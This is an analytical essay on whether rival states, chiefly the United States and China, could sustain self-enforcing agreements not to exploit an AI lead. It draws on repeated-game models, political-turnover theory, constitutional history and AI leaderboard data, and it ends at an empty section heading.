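# Self-enforcing agreements not to exploit a technological lead when relative strength cannot be verified

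## What a self-enforcing limit on a lead is

A self-enforcing limit on a lead is an agreement between two rivals developing the same powerful technology that whichever gets ahead will not use its advantage fully against the other. Either rival may come to lead, and each may fear what the other would do with a lead. No court or stronger power enforces the agreement, so each side keeps it only as long as doing so is in its interest. Economists and political scientists have long studied self-enforcing agreements in settings such as employment, constitutions and arms control. More recent work applies the theory to artificial intelligence, usually with the United States and China as the rivals.

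The leader is the party currently ahead in the technology, and the follower is the party behind. The parties can change places. Gan (2026) also treats these as generic roles in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of a pause in AI development, and observes that when one government fears falling behind, the other does too. This shared fear makes a mutual agreement worth having.

Exploitation means using a lead to take from the follower, coerce it or permanently subordinate it. Restraint means keeping to agreed limits on exploitation while able to break them, so a party too weak to do any harm does not count as restrained. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" more narrowly, asking how the United States could show that it would not threaten other states' survival even if its AI systems made that easy. The extreme case they consider is a decisive strategic advantage,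 a lead large enough for its holder to get its preferred outcomes on every front indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could confer this advantage, but a follower may still act on the fear of it.

Most leads fall short of that, and their size matters a great deal. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence. On this account, the loss depends on the gap in capabilities, so China would probably keep its standing if it stayed almost level, even if the United States crossed some threshold a week earlier. Exploitation also varies in degree, so an agreement has to settle how much the leader may take. Selling better products abroad would presumably be allowed and dictating who governs the other country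 would not, but much in between is open to dispute.

### Not exploiting a lead and not seeking one

Rivals could instead agree that nobody will try to get ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft of such an agreement, in which the United States and China lead a coalition of states that halts the advance of AI towards superintelligence. Patell and Guest set such proposals aside as a separate strategy. The distinction is useful because a limit on seeking a lead restricts research, while a limit on exploiting one restricts what the leader does to the follower. Both sides could comply with a limit on exploitation while racing as fast as they liked.

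Either can exist without the other. In Gan's model, both countries pause their capability research, and the leader stays ahead for as long as the pause lasts. The pause does not restrict what the leader may do with the lead it already has.

This report is about limits on exploiting a lead. It covers limits on seeking a lead only where they help support limits on exploitation, and there is a fairly strong reason to think they sometimes do. A follower will usually notice when a leader coerces it, but by then it may be unable to respond effectively. A cap on research can keep the gap small enough for an effective response to remain possible. However, a cap also creates a temptation to attempt breakout, a secret breach of the agreed limit meant to gain a lead before the other side responds. The complying party's response window is the time it has to detect the breach and answer it before its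 position is lost. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in means of proving how their owners use them, addresses the common criticism that states would have too strong an incentive to defect from any AI agreement. It argues that verification would make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers the expected value of defecting.

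### The test each party applies

Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, gave the basic condition that a party stops cooperating if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of what it would gain by continuing. Telser (1987), a later book chapter of the same title, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep faith when doing so would go against his interest, and the theory assumes rulers of this kind. The parties judge for themselves whether a violation has occurred, and a party that finds one has no recourse except to end the agreement.

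It is easiest to write the condition down for a situation that stays the same from one period to the next. Let *c* be what a party receives in each period while both sides keep the agreement, *b* what it receives in the period when it breaks the agreement, and *p* what it receives in every period after that, once the other side has responded. The discount factor δ is the weight the party puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient party has a higher one. The party will keep the agreement if

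*b* − *c* ≤ δ(*c* − *p*) + δ²(*c* − *p*) + δ³(*c* − *p*) + … = [δ / (1 − δ)] × (*c* − *p*)

The left side is the gain from breaking the agreement today, and the right side is the discounted loss from everything that follows.

*Repeated Games* (Ozdaglar, 2010), a lecture from an MIT course, works through an example with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Here *b* is 2, *c* is 1 and *p* is 0, so cooperation can last if δ is at least 1/2. If a single defection gave 10 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 0.9. A large lead makes cooperation harder to sustain in the same way, by raising the gain from breaking the agreement once.

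With a real technological lead the situation does not stay the same, and breaking the agreement may itself change it. The general version of the test therefore uses expectations in place of constant payoffs:

*G* ≤ δ × (*K* − *B*)

*G* is the immediate gain from breaking the agreement. *K* is the value the party expects from the next period onwards if it keeps the agreement now, and *B* is the value it expects over the same time if it breaks the agreement. Both values reflect everything that might happen later, including the chance that the follower overtakes the leader and the chance that nobody discovers the breach. An agreement is self-enforcing only if the inequality holds for both parties at every point, including when one of them is furthest ahead and *G* is largest.

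Patience helps only if *K* is larger than *B*. If a leader can use its lead to make the lead permanent, which is called entrenchment, *B* could easily be larger. A patient leader would then be more eager to break the agreement than an impatient one, because it cares more about the permanent dominance that follows. Patell and Guest make a related point about reputation. States hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which requires that the others have later opportunities to impose consequences, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer be subject to those consequences.

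### Punishment by reverting to unrestrained conduct

The value of *B* depends on what the injured party does, and the injured party also acts out of self-interest. Game theorists therefore use the idea of an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989), in work on unwritten contracts between firms and employees, credit Robert Aumann with the insight that one can view the equilibria of a game as self-enforcing agreements. Believable threats require a stricter condition called subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is still its best choice after any history of play, including histories in which somebody has just broken the agreement.

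The simplest punishment that meets this condition is to go back to how the parties would behave without an agreement. In Ozdaglar's example, both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The threat is credible because defecting is already the best reply to a rival who defects. Between technological rivals, the follower would respond to a violation by racing without limits and exploiting any lead it gained.

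Harsher threats often fail because they are not believable. Ozdaglar gives a game in which two players get 6 each if they cooperate, but the first can get 7 by deviating. The second player can punish the first by cutting his payoff to 0, but she loses 100 every time she does, so nobody should expect her to do it. A follower that threatens a ruinous war over a modest breach is in much the same position. Reversion is believable, but if the follower is weak and likely to stay weak, its unrestrained conduct may do the leader very little harm.

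Repetition also has to be open-ended. If both players know which round of a prisoner's dilemma is the last, they will defect in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation never starts. Few international rivalries have a set end date, but a technology race would come close to having one if the winner could reach a point where it no longer needed to care how the loser responded.

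### Why a possible agreement may never arise

Passing the test means that restraint can last once both sides expect it, not that they will come to expect it. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the general result in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*. If a combination of actions gives every player more than they would get in an equilibrium of the one-round game, and the players are patient enough, then the endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium in which they choose those actions in every round. The penalty for deviating is a permanent return to that one-round equilibrium.

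The theorem that allows for restraint also allows for many other outcomes. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium, because if each side expects the other to ignore the agreement, its best reply is to ignore it too. Rasmusen (1999), in a review of a book on two-party self-enforcing agreements, notes that such games have infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria, and that theorists must add further structure before they can say anything interesting. In Gan's model of an AI pause, mutual racing is still an equilibrium even when the conditions for cooperation hold. Repetition can even leave the players worse off. Ozdaglar constructs a game in which each player has an action that is best whatever the others do, and players who meet only once take it and get 2 each. When they meet repeatedly, the threat of a bad round after any deviation can hold them to an outcome worth 1 each.

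So the rivals need a way to arrive at the same expectation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how humans and machines might cooperate better, says that cooperation in repeated games needs suitable expectations to support it, such as the norm of tit-for-tat. The rivals may also disagree about which restrained equilibrium to settle on, since some leave the leader with far more than others do.

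### What is hidden, and what a party can prove

Everything so far has assumed what Ozdaglar calls perfect monitoring, in which every player sees all that the others have done. Rivals in a technology race have nothing like it, and at least three things may be hidden from them: relative strength (who is ahead, and by how much), conduct (whether the other side has kept to the agreed limits), and intentions (in particular, what the other side would do with a lead).

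It matters whether the missing information is about conduct, strength or intentions. In Gan's model, the two countries know how far apart they are, and the danger is that one of them advances in secret, so only conduct is hidden. Patell and Guest focus more on strength and intentions. A rival of the United States may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the Americans are on course to get one, or that they would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make reassurance easier, because a rival that is unsure of the threat needs less to keep it from attacking first. They also point out that intentions change as governments replace personnel and people revise their aims. Even a follower that read the leader's present intentions perfectly would have to guess what the leader will intend later, when it is much more powerful.

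Full information would not guarantee an agreement either. Dafoe and colleagues note that the players in a prisoner's dilemma already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would not help them. They face a commitment problem, in which each would like to make a promise that both want kept but will later have reason to break it. Rivals who hide nothing from each other can still have this problem, and secrecy may make it worse or, as Patell and Guest suggest, sometimes milder.

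Observing something is also different from being able to prove it, a distinction familiar from the economics of contracts. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* separates actions that the other party cannot observe from actions and circumstances that nobody can describe and verify to a third party, such as a court. Rivals who have no court have little need of proof to punish a breach, since a follower that sees one through its own intelligence service can return to unrestrained conduct without convincing anybody else. Proof matters more for reassurance, because a party that has kept the agreement may need to show its rival that it has, or the rival will punish it for something it did not do.

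Showing this can be very hard. Patell and Guest set out what a government would need to do to demonstrate that its AI systems pose no threat. Its rivals would have to believe that the systems they know about are harmless and that no other capable systems exist. To check for unknown systems, they might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country. The government may also refuse to reveal details that would help others build equally capable systems. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers future AI systems that bargain with no law above them, and argues that an agent able to interpret another's decisions may still be unable to verify them in a particular negotiation. Such transparency seems to Leskelä least plausible where one agent is much more capable than the other. If this also holds for states, a follower would find it hardest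 to check the leader when the lead is largest.

Relative strength is unverifiable when no party can prove to the others who is ahead and by how much. The parties may still have beliefs about it, and some may be accurate. But terms that bind only "the leader" are hard to apply if each side can plausibly say the other is leading, so an agreement would probably have to bind both sides equally and refer to conduct that each can observe.

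### Four views on what could hold a leader to its word

Some theorists argue that turnover can sustain restraint, because a leader that expects to be the follower one day has reason to go easy on the present follower. Others favor rules, like those in constitutions, that reduce what anyone can win with a lead and make clear to everyone else when to resist. Theorists who study shifting power are more pessimistic. They argue that a party that is pulling ahead will have reason to break its earlier promises, and a rival that foresees this may prefer to act while it still can. A fourth view, the closest to arms control, is that restraint lasts only as long as each side can detect a breakout in time to respond.

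## The case that restraint lasts when leads change hands

A leader that expects to fall behind one day may be able to influence how its rival treats it then, because the rival can base its later conduct on how the leader behaves today. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, call fear of losing power the standard explanation for why politicians don't use all the power they have. Most of the formal work concerns political parties that take turns in government, but a technological lead has the same basic structure if it can change hands.

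The strongest version of the argument requires no goodwill, because restraint works like insurance. The leader forgoes some gains now so that the other side will show the same restraint when it takes the lead. The new leader shows restraint in turn because it wants the same protection the next time it falls behind. This only requires each side to believe that the lead will change hands often enough.

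### How often is often enough

In this report's own example, one of two rivals leads in each period. If the leader shows restraint, it gets 6 and the follower gets 4. If the leader exploits its lead, it gets 8 and the follower gets 0, so exploitation destroys 2 of the 10 units that restraint would have produced. The discount factor is 0.9. After a single breach, whoever leads exploits in every later period. The turnover probability, *q*, is the chance in each period that the lead passes to the other rival.

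Write *R*ₗ for the value of being the leader under restraint, counting all future periods, and *R*ₓ for the value of being the follower. Each equals today's payoff plus the discounted value of tomorrow's position:

*R*ₗ = 6 + 0.9 × [(1 − *q*)*R*ₗ + *q* *R*ₓ]

*R*ₓ = 4 + 0.9 × [(1 − *q*)*R*ₓ + *q* *R*ₗ]

Adding the two equations gives *R*ₗ + *R*ₓ = 100. Subtracting the second from the first gives *R*ₗ − *R*ₓ = 2 / (0.1 + 1.8*q*). The leader's value is half the sum plus half the difference:

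*R*ₗ = 50 + 1 / (0.1 + 1.8*q*)

The same steps with payoffs of 8 and 0 give the leader's value under exploitation:

*E*ₗ = 40 + 4 / (0.1 + 1.8*q*)

This is also what a leader gets by breaking the agreement, since it gets 8 immediately and exploitation follows. The leader will keep to restraint if *R*ₗ is at least *E*ₗ, which means 10 ≥ 3 / (0.1 + 1.8*q*), or *q* ≥ 1/9. The payoffs are the same whichever rival leads, so the same condition applies to both.

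| Turnover probability | Leader's value under restraint | Leader's value under exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.3 | 61.1 |
| 1/9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 48.7 |
| 0.5 | 51.0 | 44.0 |

At a turnover probability of 0.05, the threat to end restraint does not deter the leader. It expects to stay ahead for so long that it prefers permanent exploitation to restraint, even though it knows it will sometimes be the victim. At 0.2, the leader still gains 2 units today by breaking the agreement, but it loses more than that later.

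If a period is one year, a turnover probability of 1/9 means that the lead changes hands about once every nine years on average. That is infrequent enough to make the argument look fairly promising. More patience lowers this threshold. For these payoffs and a discount factor δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 0.05 when δ is 0.95 and 0.25 when δ is 0.8.

The result is much more sensitive to how profitable exploitation is. If a leader gets 9 instead of 8 from exploiting its lead, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 1/3. If it gets 10, no turnover probability is high enough to sustain restraint.

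### Why exploitation has to waste something

When exploitation gives the leader 10 and the follower 0, the rivals divide the same 10 units as they would under restraint. Suppose they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they receive. A leader that shows restraint then gives up 4 units today. At best, the lead is certain to change next period and it gets 4 units back, which are worth only 3.6 today because of discounting. If the lead changes more slowly, it waits longer for those units and gives up another 4 in each period it stays ahead.

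de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, proves a similar result for two groups that compete for control of government. A group governing alone gets 1 and its opponent gets 0. If the governing group leaves its opponent's program in place, each gets an amount β. He shows that cooperation is impossible unless β is above one half, so that the two together get more than 1. Replacing the equal split with an unequal division of a fixed total doesn't rescue it.

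So restraint has to make the two parties better off combined. It might do this by avoiding waste, as in the 6/4 example. A leader that coerces its rival has to pay for the coercion, and a follower under threat will probably spend money on hiding and sabotage that it could have spent on something useful.

The other possibility is risk aversion, meaning that a party loses more from a fall in its payoff than it gains from an equal rise. Suppose exploitation gives the leader 10 and the other party 0, but each party values a payoff at its square root. Going from 6 to 10 adds about 0.7 to a party's welfare, while going from 4 to 0 subtracts 2. Restraint now holds whenever the turnover probability exceeds roughly 0.06, even though exploitation destroys no resources.

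For states, risk aversion seems the more important of the two. A government that loses its independence presumably loses much more than its rival gains by dominating it. But if each side mainly cares about being ahead of the other, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the insurance argument no longer applies.

### How the terms follow strength

The 6/4 split was an assumption, and in practice rivals would have to agree on terms as their relative strength changed. *A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) studies how two parties could do this without an enforcer. It was published in 2000 as *The dynamics of political compromise*.

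In their model, two political parties divide a fixed pie in every period, forever. The party in power has the final say over the division and could take everything. The balance of power moves among a set of states, such as a narrow majority for one party or a landslide for the other. The moves follow a Markov process, so the chances for the next period depend only on the present state. A party with a narrow majority has the same chance of a landslide next time whether its majority has been growing or shrinking.

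Dixit and his co-authors look for divisions that are self-enforcing and efficient, meaning that no other self-enforcing arrangement would make one party better off without hurting the other. In such a division, the share of the party in power depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger than it is now at some point since it last took office. This recent history affects the division even though the future balance of power depends only on how strong each party is now.

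Both parties want to smooth out the ups and downs of politics, so an efficient bargain changes the shares only when the party in power would otherwise break it. To use invented numbers, suppose a party takes office with a narrow majority and needs 55 percent of the pie to stay in the bargain. It then wins a landslide. Because it is now safer in office and has less to fear from a breakdown, it will stay only if it gets 65 percent. When its majority shrinks again, 55 percent would be enough, but cutting its share would bring back the fluctuations that both parties wanted to avoid. Its share therefore stays at 65 percent until the other party takes power.

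With a technological lead, this means the leader's share would rise whenever its lead widened. A follower that closed half the gap would get no better terms until it overtook the leader. Such a bargain also requires both sides to see how their relative strength has changed, which they could not do if they were uncertain who was ahead.

### How limits on power can reduce compromise

Less intuitively, Dixit, Grossman and Gul find that supermajority rules can produce less compromise, even though constitutions include them to constrain the use of power. Under such a rule, a party needs more than a simple majority, say two thirds of the seats, before it can decide the division alone.

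The likely mechanism is that a rule protecting the weaker party also protects a party that has broken the agreement and later loses power. Suppose that, in the 6/4 example, a rule prevents exploitation in half of all periods, chosen at random, and imposes the 6/4 split in those periods whatever happened before. In the other periods, a leader has less to lose by breaking the agreement, because the rule will protect it half the time when it is behind. The turnover probability needed for restraint rises from 1/9 to about 0.15. Two rivals with a turnover probability of 0.13 would therefore exploit each other in half of all periods under the rule, although they would never do so without it.

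The rule still does some good where turnover is rare. When the probability of turnover is below 1/9, restraint would fail even without the rule, and the rule at least halves exploitation. So it is harmful only in a fairly narrow range, although nobody could be sure in advance of being outside it.

de Figueiredo finds a related effect in governments where a group needs control of several institutions before it can change policy. The last policy to pass stays in force while control is divided. This favors whichever group wins more often, because its policies last longer once they are in place, and it therefore has even less reason to compromise than under a single institution.

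### What elections add to the argument

In 1988 the economist Alberto Alesina published a well-known application of repeated games to elections, in which two parties care about policy as well as winning. Each has reason to promise moderation before a vote, but sensible voters don't believe the promise because neither party can commit to keeping it. But if the parties expect to keep competing indefinitely, both can do better by governing nearer the middle, with each returning to its own extreme if the other stops doing so.

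Suppose one party wants a policy of −1 and the other wants 1, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the actual policy and the one it wants. Under a steady policy of 0, each party loses 1 per term. If they take turns in office and each enacts the policy it wants, each loses 0 in office and 4 out of it, an average of 2 per term. Both benefit from moderation, even though they want opposite policies, because doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

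Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Compromise*, a lecture given at MIT, analyzes a version in which voters do the punishing. Party A's preferred policy lies a distance *a* to one side of what the typical voter wants, and party B's lies a smaller distance *b* to the other side. Voters keep A in office as long as it governs in the middle, and permanently replace it with B if it ever stops. A will stay moderate if its discount factor is at least *a*²/(*a* + *b*)². When *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, this threshold is 4/9. If B becomes more extreme and *b* rises to 1.5, the threshold falls to about 1/3, because A then has more to lose from being replaced.

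This applies only in part to technological rivals. A leader that fears what its rival would do with a lead should be more eager to preserve restraint, provided it expects the lead to change hands. But voters can remove a government for abusing its power, while a country that abuses a technological lead keeps it until the follower catches up by its own efforts. Punishment will therefore come later than in Acemoglu's example, and may not come at all.

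Some moderation may appear even without such threats. Forand (2010), in *Two-Party Competition with Persistent Policies*, models parties that respond only to present circumstances and never punish past behavior. They end up alternating in office with policies on either side of the typical voter's ideal, but the swings are limited because each party dislikes the other's policies. This falls some way short of the steady compromise that Alesina considered.

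### Speed and balance

Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2009), in *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy*, extend the argument to several groups that produce goods, with the group in power deciding who consumes what. They find that the groups can sustain a wider range of efficient arrangements when power is less persistent. Acemoglu explains in his lecture that a group that takes too much now faces heavy taxation if it will probably be out of power next period, but very little if it is nearly sure to remain in power.

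The economist Mancur Olson's comparison of rulers to bandits supports the opposite conclusion. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but one who stays leaves people enough to keep producing so he can rob them again. By this reasoning, a permanent technological leader might also hold back. Acemoglu is skeptical and points out that long-lived dictators such as Mobutu, Mugabe and the Duvaliers were among the most predatory. Even where Olson is right, the bandit has reason to preserve his victims' productivity but not their freedom, so a follower would get little of what it wants from a limit on exploitation.

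However, Acemoglu and colleagues also find that economic distortions decline when one group happens to stay in power for a long time. The prospect of turnover therefore seems to encourage compromise more than actual turnover does.

In the 6/4 example, each party was equally likely to overtake the other, so only the speed of turnover mattered. de Figueiredo models the case where one side is usually stronger. In each period, group A holds power with probability γ, and group B holds it otherwise. Group A will compromise only if β, the payoff to each group under cooperation, is at least 1 − δ + δγ. For group B, the threshold is 1 − δγ. Both groups have to agree, so cooperation depends on the higher threshold, which is always the stronger group's.

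With a discount factor of 0.9, β must be at least 0.55 when the two groups are equally likely to hold power. If one group holds power 80 percent of the time, β must be at least 0.82. At 90 percent, it must be at least 0.91, which means cooperation has to give each side almost as much as governing alone.

de Figueiredo finds that cooperation is slightly easier when the groups alternate in power on a fixed schedule than when each has even odds of winning, so uncertainty about who will win next doesn't help. Under the fixed schedule, β need only be about 0.53. When chance decides, a group that breaks the agreement may stay in power for several more periods before anyone can punish it.

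Terms that favor the stronger group can partly make up for unequal strength. In a second version of the model, the groups choose a policy on a line, and large departures from a group's preferred policy hurt it disproportionately. If each group is equally likely to hold power and the discount factor is 0.9, they can sustain any compromise between about 33 and 67 percent of the way from A's ideal policy to B's. If A holds power 90 percent of the time, restraint is still possible, but the range shrinks to between 10 and 30 percent, closer to A's ideal. A technological leader that rarely expects to fall behind might likewise accept some limits, though the follower might not think them worth much.

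All these results rely on the threat of a breakdown, but the parties might not carry it out. After a breach, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and a leader that expects forgiveness has less to fear. De Figueiredo shows that his main results still hold if punishment lasts only a limited number of periods. They also hold under strategies designed so that the injured side does not want to renegotiate.

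### When the leader protects its gains instead

A leader that fears losing its position can use its time in front to put its gains beyond the other side's reach, rather than show restraint. In the political scientist Terry Moe's account of American government agencies, a group that wins power knows that its opponents will sooner or later run any agency it creates, so it protects the agency with detailed mandates and cumbersome procedures. These make the agency less effective but harder to subvert. Political scientists call this strategy insulation.

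de Figueiredo adds this option to his model. When a group first takes power it can insulate its program, which then stays in force forever but delivers only a fraction α of its normal benefit. If insulation is cheap, so that α is close to 1, both groups insulate and neither spares the other's program. If it is very costly, neither insulates, and they cooperate or fight as before. In between, only the group that seldom holds power insulates. It would otherwise get almost nothing, so even a damaged program is worth having. As the groups' chances become more equal, this middle range shrinks, and the two either both insulate or both refrain.

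In the published version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2002), the result depends on the number of veto points, the places in a political system where somebody can block a change. When there are few, a new government can easily undo whatever its predecessor tried to lock in, and groups cooperate most when election outcomes are most uncertain. When there are many, groups can insulate their policies from later governments, but only weak groups do so.

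In the 6/4 example, suppose the leader could secure a fixed payoff in every future period, whoever led. At a turnover probability of 0.2, restraint is worth 52.2 to the leader, so it would prefer any fixed payoff above about 5.2 per period, roughly 65 percent of what an exploiting leader earns while ahead. At a turnover probability of 0.5, it would accept a little over 5.1. More frequent turnover makes restraint more attractive relative to open exploitation, but it also makes the leader willing to give up more to protect its payoff from turnover. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether gains made today can survive a change of leader, and on how much the leader must give up to preserve them.

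A technological leader could make its gains outlast its lead by imposing a treaty, stationing forces abroad or taking ownership of infrastructure that its rival depends on. At the extreme, it could entrench itself. But favorable trade terms that rest only on the leader's present strength would probably disappear with that strength, and a leader whose gains are mostly of this kind has more reason to rely on restraint.

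De Figueiredo illustrates the theory with American tariffs. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of 30 Congresses and Democrats in only 5. The stronger party had little reason to compromise, and tariffs mostly rose under Republicans and fell under Democrats. In 1934 the Democrats, who had rarely been able to legislate, passed a law that moved authority over tariffs from Congress to the president, which helped their reductions last. By contrast, supporters of the 1927 law that created a federal radio regulator faced almost no organized opposition and expected none, so they gave the agency wide discretion and little protection.

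Both cases roughly fit the model, although a Republican government lowered tariffs in 1909, and de Figueiredo offers them as stylized examples rather than a test. Insulation worked in 1934 partly because American law is hard to reverse. International politics has no equivalent procedure, so a leader would have to rely on physical or economic facts that its successor couldn't easily change.

Related models show other ways in which fear of replacement can weaken restraint. In *Voting on the Budget Deficit* (1988), today's majority may borrow because it expects a future majority to spend on things today's majority dislikes. The deficit tends to be larger when the two majorities disagree more, whereas in Acemoglu's example a more extreme opponent made moderation easier. Greater hostility helps rivals keep an existing agreement because it makes a breakdown more frightening, but without an agreement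 it gives the party in power another reason to spend while it can.

Buisseret and Bernhardt study a case where today's policy becomes tomorrow's starting point. If the present leader expects gridlock later, it tries to get as much as possible now. If it expects a hostile and effective successor, it may concede something early to reduce the demand for more. They cite Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government extended the vote to working-class men. On one interpretation, this delayed further reform for nearly twenty years. A technological leader might offer its follower a modest settlement for the same reason.

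### How often the lead changes in AI

AI companies have been overtaking one another quickly. The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on Epoch's analysis, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

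These numbers overstate turnover even among companies, because they count models, and a company that replaces its own best model hasn't lost the lead. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with two from OpenAI, o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 in December. Google DeepMind took the lead in March 2025, and OpenAI regained it with o3 about two weeks later. Still, the lead passed between companies far more often than once every nine years.

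When Google overtakes OpenAI, the lead passes from one company to another but stays in the United States. In Epoch's figures, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, roughly level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 161.3 by the time Qwen3.7-Max was released. The margins of error are wide, but these figures put the Chinese model about half a year behind the American frontier.

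Half a year is a small gap, and Epoch AI also finds that in 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. But a follower that always stays four or six months behind never leads, so for the insurance argument, a steady gap of any size means a turnover probability of zero. A small gap may limit how much the leader can take, but it doesn't give the leader any reason to expect restraint from the other side later.

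The index is also a poor guide to the kind of lead that would let one state coerce another, because it measures only how models perform on tests. A state's advantage would also depend on how much computing power it has and how well its armed forces and industries use the technology, and these probably change more slowly than the ranking of models. But China could overtake the United States in military use while remaining behind on the index, in which case Epoch's figures would understate turnover among states.

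Competition among companies doesn't test the theory of restraint either. A company that leads the index for seven weeks can't seize its competitors' property, because courts and police would stop it, but states have no such protection from one another. A government deciding whether to hold back also has to judge its chance of losing the lead in the future, so its rivals can take reassurance from frequent changes in the past only if that government expects them to continue.

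## The case for rules that lower the stakes and coordinate resistance

A leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to insure itself against falling behind. It may still hold back if a breach would turn people it depends on against it, or if the rules leave it too little to gain. Both ideas come from work on constitutions, which are hard to enforce for the same reason as a limit on exploiting a lead. A government commands the army and the police, so no stronger power can make it obey its own constitution. Most democratic constitutions fail, and those adopted between 1789 and 2005 had an estimated half-life of sixteen years (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012).

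### How a ruler exploits one citizen at a time

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. In the simplest version, a sovereign controls the government and two citizens have to keep it within bounds. The sovereign will fall if both citizens resist, but can survive if only one does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sovereign tries to take 3 from citizen A, and that each citizen who resists loses 1. If A and citizen B both resist, A keeps the 3. If only one resists, the sovereign takes the 3 anyway and the resister still loses 1. A would therefore resist only if B did too. But the sovereign is taking nothing from B, so if the problem arises only once, B does nothing. A foresees this and gives in too.

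B has a reason to help if it might be a victim later. Suppose that if B stands aside once, neither citizen ever helps the other again, and the sovereign takes 3 from one of them in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, B will resist if it expects to be the victim in at least 4 percent of those periods.

However, the sovereign can share what it takes. If it gives 1 of the 3 to whichever citizen it spared, B loses that share by resisting, on top of the losses from resistance itself, and can expect more such shares if it does not resist. B will now resist only if it expects to be the victim at least 31 percent of the time. Weingast argues that citizens in such unequal positions will find it hard to coordinate on their own.

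They may also disagree about what counts as a violation. A may see a new tax as theft while B sees it as ordinary government, and a citizen who wrongly expects the other to join in resists alone. A clear limit helps if both citizens treat crossing it as the signal to act. Game theorists call this a focal point, something people converge on because each expects the others to do so. The sovereign also knows where the limit is and has reason to respect it.

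*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) uses England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 as one of its main examples. Many Tories had stood by while the crown moved against their Whig opponents, and they turned against James II only when he threatened them as well. Parliament then wrote down what a monarch could not do, which made it easier for both parties to recognize any later violation.

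### Lowering the stakes in the early United States

Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, ask why some constitutions survive and apply their answer to the early United States. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, build on that work and set out three conditions for a constitution to last. It must lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful groups, give citizens focal points for resisting officials who overstep, and be able to adapt over time. When limits lower the stakes, people lose less if the other side wins, so they have less reason to use force to keep it out. But limits lower the stakes only if people expect them to hold, which depends on the focal points.

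America's first federation could not adapt because the Articles of Confederation required every state to approve an amendment. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, describe how Rhode Island effectively killed a proposed import duty that Congress needed in order to borrow abroad. Congress also relied on the states to contribute money voluntarily, and each had an incentive to let the others pay. The Constitution of 1787 solved much of the problem and sharply limited the states' ability to threaten one another. But it did so by creating a national government with power over citizens in every state, and rival countries have no such government above them.

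Mittal and Weingast judge that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. The Constitution protected slaveholders in several ways, for instance by requiring compensation when the government took private property. Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, argues that these clauses could not have stopped a determined antislavery coalition, and that the real protection was an informal rule that kept the numbers of slave and free states equal. Each section had eight states by 1796, and Congress then admitted new ones in pairs until 1850. Since every state has two senators, the South could block any national law against slavery. Most Northerners therefore saw little point in trying to pass one, and the South could lose other political contests without endangering slavery.

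The enslaved people had no say in this bargain. The theory requires limits that satisfy groups strong enough to wreck the agreement, so a stable bargain can still be terrible for everyone else. Two technological rivals might likewise refrain from exploiting each other while exploiting weaker countries.

The balance failed in the 1850s. Immigration made the North grow faster, and rising slave prices made slavery unprofitable in the West, so the South ran out of plausible new slave states. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but Weingast argues that even if he meant it, he could not bind the next president. Slaveholders now had only a promise in place of their veto, and eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded. A follower would have the same complaint about assurances from a leader's current government.

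Because anyone could count the free and slave states, the balance between them was fairly easy to maintain, and slaveholders could see when they had lost it for good. Technological rivals have nothing comparable to count, so a follower might not know when its protection had lapsed, or might wrongly conclude that it had.

### Why a leader might want a court that can depose it

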